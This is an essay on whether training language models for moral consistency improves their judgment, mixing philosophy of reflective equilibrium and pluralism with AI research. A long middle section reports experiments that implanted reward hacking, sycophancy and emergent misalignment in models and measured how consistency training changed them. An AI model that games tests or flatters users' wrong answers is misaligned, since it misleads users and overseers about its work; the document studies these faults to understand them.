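Making verdicts more consistent doesn't reliably bring them closer to human ones. *Consistency Is Not Validity* trained a model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels, which made its verdicts depend less on the order of the options. After training, the model gave evasive advice in 6.2% of everyday cases, down from 25.5%, but it also chose the accepted moral of a classical fable slightly less often, in 53.4% of cases instead of 56.5%. Adding four well-chosen example answers to the original model's prompt reduced the effect of option order even more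 than the training did.

### What agreement with annotators shows

Alizadeh and colleagues scored the results against human labels that the models were not given during the search. A rise from 65% to 86% therefore means the model agreed more often with particular groups of people. Norm Bank's creators present it as a record of what its participants thought, not as a standard of what is right. The short ETHICS scenarios came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, while many longer ones came from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Agreement on both benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Norm Bank includes commonsense items from ETHICS.

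The ETHICS dataset excludes ambiguous items and keeps those on which most annotators agreed, such as four out of five. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes most of the cases in which people need moral advice. A high score shows that a model can classify feeding bad meat to a dog as wrong, but it is little evidence that the model would be perceptive about moving a confused mother into a care home.

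The benchmark also can't measure improvement beyond its annotators' judgment. Suppose they are wrong about 10% of the items. A model with perfect moral judgment would then score 90%. A model that scored 96% would differ from the annotators on only 4% of items, so it would have to share their mistakes on at least 6%.

Part of the gain may have little to do with morality. A base model given a single claim may not recognise what kind of answer is wanted, but it can work out the task from many labelled claims. Some of the verdicts that changed may therefore have been poor guesses about the question rather than moral opinions. Data contamination may also explain some of the gain, because these benchmarks and the Reddit forum are public and a base model may have been trained on some of the cases with their verdicts.

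Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have "latent moral reasoning capacities". The best argument for this is that the search began with random labels and had no answer key. If a student sorted 1,000 unmarked cases almost exactly as a panel of experienced people did, she might have been lucky on a few, but she would need some grasp of what the panel was judging to match it on hundreds. If the panel's verdicts were also careful and largely unanimous, they would resemble Rawls's considered judgments, and agreeing with them would be a sign of moral competence.

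The argument is good, provided "competence" means the ability to tell which acts people would condemn on reflection. A quasi-realist who shares most of the annotators' attitudes can also say that a model that comes to agree with them has improved in those respects. She is then using the benchmark as a summary of cases she would judge the same way.

But the model's agreement with the annotators is weak evidence that they are right. The model learned its moral concepts from human writing, so its judgments aren't independent of theirs. Agreement is also weak evidence that the model has the attitudes in question and not just the concepts.

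Examining the cases where the model and the annotators disagree would show more about whether the model's judgment is good. Mistral scored 96% on the commonsense section, so it disagreed with the annotators on about 40 of 1,024 cases. Someone could read all of these in an afternoon and decide for each one whether the model or the annotators had judged better.

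## When greater coherence entrenches moral error

If someone reads those 40 cases and finds that the model was wrong in some of them, more coherence training won't necessarily correct the errors, because a mistaken verdict can fit the rest of an outlook better than the right one would. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett found a famous example of this in a novel.

### Huck's conscience

In chapter 16 of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck, a white boy, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they get close to the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck starts to feel guilty for helping to steal the property of Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never done Huck any harm. He feels worse when Jim says he will steal his own children if he can't buy them. Huck sets off in the canoe to report Jim, who calls after him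 that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. When two men hunting runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck says he's white. Afterwards, Huck thinks he did wrong out of weakness.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, reads the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By sympathy he means any fellow-feeling, such as pity or a reluctance to hurt someone. Such a feeling is not itself a judgment about what one ought to do. By a bad morality he means one whose principles he deeply disapproves of, and he admits that he can't prove his own is better. He points out that Huck has arguments for turning Jim in but none for protecting him. When Jim calls him a friend, Huck feels sick, but he doesn't think about what friends owe each other.

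Suppose someone set out to make Huck consistent. His principles, his beliefs about ownership and his verdicts on theft already fit together. Only his reluctance to betray Jim conflicts with them, so the smallest change would be to remove it, which would make him a worse person. Bennett doesn't discuss coherence in these terms, but the point follows from his reading. The change would even feel like progress to Huck, who feels "easy, and happy, and light as a feather" as soon as he decides to report Jim.

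Huck could also become coherent by deciding that nobody can own a person, so that Jim is not stealing anything. Bennett says this never occurs to Huck, because he can't imagine any morality except the one he grew up with. Instead, Huck gives up on morality and resolves to do whatever comes handiest. This works well while his feelings are kind, but Bennett thinks people also need principles for when they are angry, depressed or selfish.

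Bennett compares Huck with two men who stuck to their principles. Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps, praised SS officers for remaining "decent fellows" while they carried out mass murder. Bennett thinks Himmler acted against some remaining human sympathy, and that this conflict caused his nausea and stomach convulsions. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards believed that sinners deserved endless torment and that the saved would rejoice to see it. Bennett suspects that ordinary sympathy played little part in Edwards's life, and considers his morality even worse than Himmler's.

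Of the three, Edwards seems to have had the most coherent outlook. But Himmler's inner conflict didn't save his victims, so incoherence isn't a virtue either. Incoherence was valuable in Huck because his sympathy was better than his principles and kept him from acting on them.

Bennett recommends checking one's principles against one's sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen, for example, entered the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and wrote about a man choking in a gas attack to show what was wrong with the idea that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. But Bennett doesn't give sympathy a "blank cheque". A mother whose sick child clings to her in terror should still let the doctor examine him.

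Bennett also says his own morality could improve by changing in ways he would be glad of afterwards. But being glad of a change can't be enough to show that it was an improvement, because the prison officer in the spiral of decline was glad of every change too.

James Montmarquet argues that Huck isn't praiseworthy for helping Jim, because he doesn't believe he should. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Bennett against this objection. The dispute affects what coherence would require of Huck. If only his moral beliefs count, his outlook is already fairly coherent, and his sympathy merely interferes with it. An expressivist can't easily take that view, because she holds that moral judgments are themselves attitudes, and Huck's reluctance to betray Jim looks like part of his sensibility.

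### Whether reflective equilibrium only tidies prejudice

Huck's case also raises a difficulty for reflective equilibrium. If a person starts with a slave-owning society's judgments and adjusts them until they fit together, the result may be a more coherent defence of slavery. Richard Brandt, R. M. Hare and Peter Singer all made similar objections. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think that the strength of a person's initial moral beliefs corresponds to their credibility. He later wrote that the process seemed to be no more than a "re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Hare and Singer worried that prejudice, religious education and unexamined dogma shape many of people's initial moral intuitions.

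Setting aside judgments formed in haste or out of self-interest doesn't remove the problem. One of Miss Watson's neighbours could be calm, have nothing to gain and know a good deal about slavery, and still think that Huck should return Jim. Rawls also said that people can discard hesitant judgments. Huck is confident that stealing is wrong, but once he has set off in the canoe he isn't sure whether he is glad he started. This filter would keep his belief about stealing and might discard his doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case of someone on the far right who is somewhat drawn to equality but has little confidence in it.

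Beisbart and Brun (2024) give the most thorough reply in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* They think it is unreasonable to expect any method of justification to turn arbitrary beliefs into sensible ones, but that a method should help people find and correct beliefs they have no good reason to hold. Background theories are one way to do this. Someone who thinks a coin is due to land tails after five heads has to give up that belief if she also has good reason to accept probability theory. Reflective equilibrium also requires people to look for simple principles that cover many cases, so they may have to revise judgments that were already consistent. Someone whose starting judgments are bad enough may never reach equilibrium.

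Beisbart and Brun also accept that coherence can only add to credibility that some judgments already have. For example, a dozen witnesses who agree are convincing if each saw the accident, but not if they are all repeating a rumour.

These replies refute the claim that reflective equilibrium can only make prejudices more coherent. Whether it does more depends on the information and theories available to the person. If Huck's neighbours also believe that enslaved parents hardly miss their children, a true account of Jim's grief would challenge their defence of slavery, but a theory they had learned from one another would not. Beisbart and Brun leave the question of which judgments have credibility of their own to other theories. So reflective equilibrium, as they describe it, doesn't determine whether Huck should trust his pity or his respect for property.

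Brophy relies on similar replies when he recommends the method to AI developers, but consistency training often has no equivalent of an independent background theory. It compares a model's answers with other answers from the same model, so Brandt's objection applies to it more strongly than to the method Brandt was criticising.

### Training faulty models to be consistent

Africa and Mani, of the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether this kind of training reduces or worsens existing faults. They trained copies of each of seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, to have one of four faults.

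- **Reward hacking** is getting a high score by exploiting how a task is marked instead of doing the task. A model asked to write a program might write one that only recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.
- **Emergent misalignment** is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example. Here, the models learned to give risky financial advice. The researchers then asked about unrelated subjects, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world.
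- **Sycophancy** took an arithmetical form. The models learned from about 20 examples in which a user gave the greatest common divisor of two numbers correctly and the assistant confirmed it. In the test, the user was wrong, and might say that the largest number dividing both 48 and 18 was 8, when it is 6.
- A **spurious correlation** is an accidental pattern that a model relies on. In the restaurant reviews used for training, the word "ambiance" went with favourable ratings, so the models learned to predict a good rating whenever they saw it.

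For each fault, Africa and Mani trained the five smaller models five times and the two largest once, producing 108 faulty models. They then applied seven consistency methods to these models. Five of the methods have the faulty model answer new questions, then fine-tune it on pseudo-labels made from its answers. Self-Confidence keeps whichever of three answers the model assigns the highest probability, while Diverse-Decoding uses a separate model to choose among answers generated in three different ways. Multi-View keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. In Self-Refinement the model improves a draft, and in Self-Rewarding it scores its own answer and learns to produce the answer with the score attached. The other two methods match the model's answers or its activations across slanted and clean prompts.

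The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often the smaller models showed each fault. A minus sign means the fault became less common.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse-Decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-View | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
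| Self-Refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Matching answers | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Matching activations | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

Training reduced reward hacking in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy in only 25%. It reduced spurious correlations in 50%, as one would expect if it had no systematic effect on them. Africa and Mani report 602 runs in total, but their results cover 682. They seem to have counted 80 runs for the last two methods combined, although each had 80.

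Results varied widely around the averages. Diverse-Decoding reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6, and increased it in about a fifth of runs. The increase in sycophancy is clear across all the methods combined, but only Self-Confidence and activation matching had statistically significant increases individually after correction for multiple comparisons.

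The large effects in the last two rows also call for caution. On a general knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%, models averaged about 26% after answer matching and about 28% after activation matching. Africa and Mani describe this as trading capability for safety. A model that has lost that much ability may stop cheating because it can no longer cheat competently. It may also agree with a user's wrong answer because agreeing is easier than doing the sum.

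### Choosing the answer that scores best

Several of these methods generate a few answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a theorem about when this makes a fault more common. Let η(s) be the chance that an answer with score s is faulty, and suppose the method draws k answers independently and breaks ties at random. If η(s) never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be faulty as one picked at random, and a larger k never lowers the risk. If η(s) never rises with the score, the chosen answer is at most as likely to be faulty as a random one, and a larger k never raises the risk.

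Suppose that a model judges quarrels, and its fault is siding with whoever tells the story. Half its answers score high because they sound confident, and 60% of those have the fault. The other half score low, and 20% of those have it. A single answer is then faulty 40% of the time, since that is the average of 60% and 20%. If the method draws k answers, the chance that they all score low is (1/2)ᵏ. In that case it has to keep a low-scoring answer, and otherwise it keeps a high-scoring one. So

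P(the chosen answer is faulty) = 0.6 − 0.4 × (1/2)ᵏ.

This gives a fault rate of 50% for the better-scoring of two answers and 57.5% for the best of four, and the rate approaches 60% as k grows. If instead 20% of confident answers and 60% of hesitant ones had the fault, choosing the best-scoring answer would lower the rate from 40% to 30% with two answers and 22.5% with four. Choosing this way can therefore help or harm, depending on what the score rewards.

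The theorem is correct, but it doesn't explain most of the experimental results. In most of the cases Africa and Mani measured, high-scoring and low-scoring answers differed by less than ten points in how often they were faulty. Selection should therefore have had little effect, yet the training changed the models' behaviour considerably.

They also varied the number of answers, but only for reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B. If selecting among answers caused the effect, drawing more answers should have strengthened it. With Self-Rewarding, training on a single answer cut reward hacking by 22% of its starting rate, while training on the best of eight had no effect. Diverse-Decoding reduced reward hacking with one answer but increased it with two or four.

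### A shift in the whole distribution of answers

Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is probably a shift in the whole distribution of answers. As a group, the pseudo-labels differ from what the faulty model would normally write, even if the method doesn't favor good answers over bad ones. For example, asking a model to improve its drafts might make all of them more formal, and a model trained on the revised drafts might lose some habits that went with its old style.

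They define the size of the shift as

E[ KL( Q(· | x) ‖ P(· | x) ) ],

where P(· | x) is the faulty model's distribution of answers to question x, Q(· | x) is the distribution of pseudo-labels, and E is the average over questions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same.

In a simpler method used for comparison, the model wrote one answer to each question, taking the most probable next word at every step, and then learned from those answers with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average and emergent misalignment by 0.8. Self-Confidence, Multi-View and Self-Rewarding did not reduce reward hacking significantly more, so training on a model's own answers seems to account for much of the improvement.

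By contrast, the simple training lowered sycophancy by only 0.7 points on average, while Self-Refinement raised it by 7.8 and Self-Rewarding by 6.0. Selecting or revising answers may therefore contribute to the rise in sycophancy. This evidence is weaker, because only Multi-View differed significantly from the simple training in a direct comparison, and the methods also differed in how randomly they generated text. When Africa and Mani used a separate reward model to choose the answers, sycophancy did not fall in 18 of 20 runs, though the average increase was only 1.5 points.

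In another test on reward hacking, replacing half the labels with answers from an ordinary model of the same size doubled the reduction, from 19.5% to 39% of the starting rate. Replacing half with answers from a much larger model, which one might expect to give better answers, almost eliminated it. This supports the idea that the overall character of the answers matters more than their individual quality. But Africa and Mani infer the role of the shift largely by ruling out selection, without showing that larger shifts cause larger changes, and they say a complete causal account is still missing.

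### Brittle and stable faults

Reward hacking and sycophancy were about equally common before this training, at 76% and 78% on average, yet reward hacking fell and sycophancy rose. The training therefore wasn't simply strengthening whatever the models did most often, and a shift in the answers doesn't by itself explain the difference.

Africa and Mani suggest that whether consistency training can correct a fault depends on how the fault responds to small changes. A brittle fault appears only with some wordings, samples or formats, while a stable fault appears with all of them. If a model cheats on a programming task when asked directly but does the work when asked to explain its steps, training it to be consistent may lead it to do the work in both cases. If a model tells every user that their sum is right, its answers already agree, so comparing them won't reveal a mistake.

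To test this idea, they compared the answers that a smaller and a larger model gave to the same prompts. The answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while the models cheated in many different ways. The comparison is suggestive, but it measures variation between two models. A better test would measure how much one model's behaviour varies with the wording of the prompt, and whether that variation predicts the effect of training.

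Whether a fault is brittle may also depend on the model. In the two models with 70 billion weights, reward hacking fell in none of the ten runs and rose by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suspect that larger models cheat more systematically, which would make the fault stable. Emergent misalignment, however, fell in all ten runs, by 22.2 points on average. These results are preliminary because there was only one faulty copy of each large model per fault, but they give developers a reason not to assume that a method will have the same effect on a bigger model.

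The researchers also suggest that consistency training removes borderline harmful answers and leaves the worst ones relatively untouched. A judge model rated answers to the emergent misalignment questions from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted human values. Training reduced the misalignment rate by 6.7 points when every answer below 40 counted as misaligned, but by 1.6 points when only answers below 20 did. The researchers may be right, but if the worst answers were rare to begin with, a fall of 1.6 points could be a large share of them.

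The sycophancy result seems to contradict the earlier experiments in which matching answers or activations made models less sycophantic. Africa and Mani explain that those experiments started with ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually good, whereas theirs started with models that were already sycophantic. This is plausible in general but less convincing for their own clean prompts, at least in the example they give, which asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A model can get that wrong, but the prompt includes no answer from the user for it to agree with, so the loss of general ability may be a better explanation in that case.

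Earlier training also made a large difference. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points. In the version that its developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions, the average change was −0.2 points. Most people use models fine-tuned this way, so the main harmful result may not apply to the models they use. It could still matter to a developer who applies consistency training to a base model before fine-tuning it to follow instructions.

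### From arithmetic to moral error

The theorem applies equally to morality because it covers any property that an answer either has or lacks, such as being callous or blaming a tenant for being poor. Before using a score to select moral verdicts, a developer could have people read a few hundred of them and check whether high-scoring verdicts are callous more often than low-scoring ones. This takes moral judgment, but it is much less work than discovering the problem after training.

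The experiments also give developers good reason not to assume that consistency training is harmless. It changed faults it was not designed to affect, lessening some and worsening others. On a standard test of forbidden requests, the faulty models' average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after training, where a higher score means more harmful help. One passage in the paper's appendix describes the increase as a gain in safety, but the main text describes it as more harmful compliance, which fits how the test works.

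It is a conjecture that moral prejudices behave like the sycophancy in these experiments. The sycophantic models made mistakes about common divisors, and the researchers had implanted the fault with a handful of examples. A prejudice absorbed from millions of pages of human writing might be more stable, because it could affect how the model understands a case however the user words it. It might also be less stable, because the same pages contain many objections to it. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

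The experiment with dilemmas from classic novels offers some evidence from moral cases. The training reduced sensitivity to the order of the options, which looks like a brittle fault. It barely changed the tendency to side with the storyteller, which looks like a stable fault, but that tendency didn't get worse.

Moral cases are also more complicated than the arithmetic ones because the brittle behaviour can be good. In the experiments, the stable behaviour was agreeing with a wrong answer, and the brittle behaviour that disappeared was mostly bad. Huck's respect for slave-owners' property is stable, but his mercy appears only when Jim speaks to him as a friend. A method that removes whatever varies from one occasion to the next would remove that mercy.

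Something similar could happen to a model that usually dismisses the suffering of fish. Suppose it does so in 70% of its answers, but in the other 30% it notices that a fish on a deck takes several minutes to die, and condemns leaving it there. If a developer samples nine independent answers and uses the majority verdict as the pseudo-label, that verdict will be dismissive about 90% of the time. If the model had noticed the suffering in 70% of its answers, the same procedure would favour noticing it just as strongly. Africa and Mani did not test majority voting, but the calculation doesn't depend on their results.

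They advise developers to correct stable faults before consistency training and to test models again afterwards. This is straightforward in arithmetic, because anyone can check that 8 doesn't divide 18. A stable moral fault has to be recognised before it can be corrected, which may be hard if the people checking share it. A developer can at least keep the answers that lose the vote and have people read them before training makes them rarer. The readers should include people whom the majority verdict would harm. Jim, for example, would not have marked Huck's lie to the slave hunters as a mistake, though Huck's neighbours would have.

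## Whether pressure for coherence favours a single moral theory

A majority vote removes verdicts that a model seldom gives. If a developer rewarded a model for explaining its verdicts with as few principles as possible, training could also remove verdicts that the model always gives, if they don't fit the principles that explain the others. Suppose Nadia promised her dying uncle that she would spend his savings on restoring his boat, and she now learns that a children's hospice could do far more good with the money. A model may tell her to keep her promise however she words the question. But if most of its other verdicts fit the principle of doing the most good, the easiest way for it to use fewer principles is to tell her to give the money to the hospice.

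### One principle, several or none

Monism is the view that one basic principle settles all moral questions. The best-known example is utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare. A utilitarian can care about promises because people's lives go better when they can trust one another, but can't give Nadia's promise any weight beyond its effects.

Pluralists think that keeping the promise to the uncle and relieving the children's suffering each matter in their own right. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) describes pluralism as the view that there are several distinct values, which often conflict, and that no common unit or fixed order of priority settles the conflicts. So on this view, truths about values need not form a system. For a pluralist, Nadia's choice isn't arbitrary, because she can have good reasons for thinking that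 the promise matters more here, even if she can't say how many weeks of hospice care it is worth.

A pluralist may still believe that having made a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when other reasons outweigh it. Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of particularism, denies this. He claims that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Enjoyment usually makes an event better, but a crowd's enjoyment of a public hanging makes the hanging worse. Similarly, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to her, but it seems to be no reason at all if you then discover that she stole it from a library.

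Defenders of principles reply that these examples describe the reason too loosely. They say that enjoyment always counts if it is innocent, and that having borrowed something always counts if it came from its rightful owner. Dancy doubts that the list of such qualifications ever has to end. If he is right, a person can judge well without a finished set of principles to apply.

A particularist can be consistent, because she can give the same verdict on any two cases that are exactly alike. Consistency therefore doesn't favour monism. The pressure towards monism comes from a stronger demand, that a few principles should account for many verdicts. Rawls made this demand part of reflective equilibrium. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that a person's scheme of principles "characterizes their moral sensibility". Dancy would deny that any such scheme could fully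 characterize it.

### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) expressed the demand for coherence as a formula. Their simulated agent has commitments, which are the claims it accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The commitments and theory together receive three scores, each between 0 and 1.

Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments:

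A = 1 − (D/N)²

N is the number of questions on which the agent can take a side. D rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to entail, and by 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which the agent has no view.

Systematicity rewards a theory that entails a lot from a few principles:

S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)²

Here p is the number of principles and c is the number of claims they entail, including themselves.

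Faithfulness measures how much of its starting point the agent has kept:

F = 1 − (L/N)²

L is the number of original commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed.

The total is a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1:

Z = α_A·A + α_S·S + α_F·F

The agent chooses the theory that scores best given its commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats this until neither changes.

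One of the simulations shows that the worry about discarded verdicts is realistic. The agent started with five commitments, and two rival principles each explained three of them. It adopted one principle and at first kept a leftover commitment by treating it as an extra principle. It then removed the extra principle to simplify the theory, and finally gave up the commitment. The commitment contradicted nothing else the agent accepted, but keeping it would have made the theory too complex. Beisbart and colleagues say that commitments with few connections to the rest typically disappear in this way.

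The agent ended up with one of the two rival principles by chance, so a preference for simplicity can favour having a single theory without favouring any particular one. Agents may also fail to agree with one another. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community in which every agent was sure to reach an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

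### An example in which only the weights change

Suppose that a model starts with six verdicts, which three narrow principles would explain in pairs:

- **Help people in danger when it costs you little.** Call an ambulance for an injured cyclist, and lend a lost walker your phone.
- **Give scarce things to those who need them most.** Give the last hospital bed to the sicker patient, and the last food parcel to the hungrier family.
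- **Don't betray people who trust you.** Restore the uncle's boat, and keep a colleague's secret even though revealing it would do slightly more good.

A single principle of maximising welfare entails the first four verdicts and contradicts the last two. N is 10, counting the six verdicts, the three narrow principles and the welfare principle.

If the model adopts the welfare principle and changes its verdicts to match, it reverses two of its original commitments, so F = 1 − (2/10)² = 0.96. If it adopts the three narrow principles, it keeps all six verdicts, but S = 1 − (2/10)² = 0.96. In both cases the theory fits the final verdicts perfectly, so A is 1.

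| Outlook | A | S | F | Z when α_S = 0.55 and α_F = 0.10 | Z when α_S = 0.10 and α_F = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare principle only | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.978 |
| Three narrow principles | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.978 | 0.996 |

Nadia's case is the same in both columns, and so is the weight on account, 0.35. With the first set of weights, which Beisbart and colleagues used in their own illustrations, the welfare principle wins, so Nadia should give the money away. Swapping the weights on systematicity and faithfulness makes the piecemeal theory win, so she should restore the boat. In each column, the winner also beats every other combination of theory and commitments that the model could adopt.

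Neither set of weights would satisfy a particularist. If the model treated each of its six verdicts as a separate principle, S would be only 0.49. Those six principles can never score higher overall than the three narrow ones, which preserve the same verdicts and are more systematic. So Dancy's objection is to counting systematicity as a merit at all.

Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method should fix the weights, whether the weights should depend on the subject, or whether each person may choose them. They also point out that we can't assess Brandt's complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative until the weights are set, because more weight on faithfulness makes the method more conservative. A developer can't use a formula to choose the weights, and the choice partly determines how much a verdict like Nadia's counts against a tidy theory.

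Existing training methods don't count principles in this way, and a pluralist model could satisfy most consistency training. Internal Coherence Maximization comes closer, since it rewards labels that predict one another and has no term for faithfulness, so little stops it from changing a verdict that the other labels don't predict. Even so, several independent patterns could make the labels predictable without a single underlying principle.

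### Queloz on gaps in moral knowledge

Developers might hope that coherence will correct a model's moral mistakes as it can correct factual ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2024 that models can overcome errors in their training data because there is a "relatively simple web of truth", while lies are disconnected from it. Queloz agrees that coherence could in principle correct errors in subjects such as geography, but argues that it works much less well for ethics and politics.

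He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a noughts-and-crosses grid contains exactly one x. Someone who knows that the x is in neither the top row nor the bottom row, and not in the right-hand square of the middle row, can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. If that last fact were missing from a model's training data, the model could infer it from the others. Connections between facts also help expose falsehoods. A detective may believe several witnesses who have agreed on a false story, until the story conflicts with something she has established independently.

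If pluralists are right, moral claims support fewer inferences of this kind. Knowing that Nadia should keep her promise to her uncle doesn't tell a model whether a surgeon should break a promise to her daughter to operate on a stranger. Moral reasons can also conflict without either being mistaken, whereas if one atlas puts Paris west of Prague and another puts it east, one of them is wrong. The promise can be a real reason to restore the boat while the children's suffering is a real reason not to. If Nadia restores it, she may still feel regret and give some of her own money to the hospice. Her regret would make little sense if she had simply been mistaken about the children.

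Queloz therefore objects to a project that extracted moral requirements from a language model and filtered them for consistency. He argues that if the values themselves conflict, filtering for consistency misrepresents them. He also thinks that the less systematic morality is, the more a decision depends on the person who has to act. A model can remind Nadia of considerations she has missed, but she still has to judge what is most important in her situation.

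Some of this depends on treating conflicts of value as inconsistencies, which they need not be. "The promise is a reason to restore the boat" and "the children's suffering is a reason not to" can both be true. A pluralist model can therefore be consistent, and a filter that removed only real contradictions would keep both claims. Queloz's point about gaps still holds, because it requires only that moral verdicts be hard to infer from one another.

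How hard they are to infer is partly an empirical question. Alizadeh and colleagues' search recovered most human verdicts on everyday matters, so ordinary moral opinion must contain a good deal of pattern. But deep conflicts of value are probably rare in such verdicts, so the result doesn't show that a model could work out an answer to Nadia's question the same way.

Quasi-realists have a further reason to be wary of simplicity. Queloz quotes a 1978 essay in which David Wiggins and Bernard Williams argue that a physicist looking for the simplest theory hopes to find an order beneath the observations, whereas ethics has no such hidden level. A quasi-realist cannot easily claim that a simple moral theory is more likely to match independent moral facts. Blackburn includes coherence, but not simplicity, among his examples of what he admires. There may still be practical reasons to value simplicity.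 For instance, people with a few clear principles may find it harder to make exceptions in their own favour. In another paper from the same year, Queloz (2025) gives five reasons for making thought systematic and argues that they should determine how systematic an AI model needs to be and when.

### The case for reasonable inconsistency

Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), go further and argue that language models should be "reasonably morally inconsistent". They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency of each kind is sometimes justified and desirable. In their view, consistency remains the norm, and a model may depart from it only for a recognisable moral or contextual reason that it makes clear.

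Suppose a model normally refuses to help anyone read another person's messages. A mother whose twelve-year-old has been missing since the morning asks for help getting into his tablet, and the model helps her and explains why it made an exception. A benchmark that checked only whether the model kept to its rule would mark this as a failure.

But if the model's reason is good, it is also a moral difference between this request and the usual ones, so the model has broken its stated rule without treating like cases differently. Some apparently justified inconsistencies are of this kind, and a benchmark could allow for them by checking how a model treats relevantly similar cases. Others are harder to explain by a moral difference between cases, such as keeping both a principle and a conflicting verdict while deciding which to revise. *Inconsistency in Ethics*, a 2020 paper, argues more generally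 that inconsistency can be a productive part of moral life.

Transparency is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a fluent model can find a respectable reason for almost any exception. Tennant and colleagues found that models' reasons tended to follow what the user already wanted to do. The explanation is still useful because people can test it. If a missing child justifies the exception, the model should make it for a rude father as well as a polite mother, and withdraw it once the child is safely home.

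Stenseke and colleagues criticise recent benchmarks for treating moral consistency as an unqualified good. Researchers do use consistency to measure quality. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) measures a model's alignment with human values by the consistency of its beliefs, and *TrolleyBench* scores models on how they handle clarifying and contradictory follow-up questions. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) also want evaluations to assess consistency, but alongside reasonableness, and they reject scoring moral verdicts against a single correct answer. Their disagreement with Stenseke and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, since a reasonable judge would presumably accept the exception for the missing boy.

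### The monist's reply

A monist can admit that pressure for simplicity would discard some moral verdicts, but reply that those verdicts may be mistaken. Around 1785, the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay he never published, arguing that the law should not punish sex between men. He examined the claims that it caused harm and found little to support them. Nearly everyone around him felt certain that sex between men was wrong. Their verdict fitted badly with a concern for welfare, and most of his readers today would say that the verdict was mistaken.

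The psychologist Joshua Greene, whom Queloz discusses, favours a utilitarian approach to AI for a related reason. He thinks people must make their values clear and consistent before putting them into machines, and that utilitarianism offers "a unified system for weighing values". Monists also have arguments that don't depend on simplicity. For example, the economist John Harsanyi derived utilitarianism from assumptions about rational choice.

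Bentham's example shows that a moral theory can contradict a widespread conviction without failing. But discarding convictions that don't fit a theory would also have removed Huck's reluctance to betray Jim, which fitted just as badly with the principles he had learned. A conviction that fits poorly may be a prejudice or an insight, so a developer needs some other reason to distrust it. Bentham had one, because the condemnation relied on claims about harm that he could examine separately.

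In Nadia's case, a monist might say that parents teach children to keep promises because the practice is useful, and that people go on feeling bound even when breaking a promise would do more good. That could be true, and it would explain why her promise feels binding, but it wouldn't show that promises matter only because they are useful. People's concern for strangers' welfare could be explained in a similar way, and few utilitarians would take that as a reason to stop caring. The explanation gives Nadia a reason to discount her promise only if it shows that she has overlooked or misunderstood something.

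### Which theories models use

If existing training pushed models towards one moral theory, their reasoning should show it. *MoReBench* (2025) includes 150 scenarios that test how well models reason within five ethical theories. For each scenario, experts in moral philosophy listed what a good argument within a given theory would include or avoid, and a judge model checked the reasoning of 14 models against the list. The average scores were 65.9% for Kantian ethics, which is based on duties, and 64.8% for Bentham's utilitarianism. Models did worse with Aristotelian virtue ethics, at 58.0%, and at 56.7% with contractarianism, the view that moral rules are those that self-interested people would agree to. Scores ranged from 41.3% to 72% on the fifth theory, contractualism, which bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

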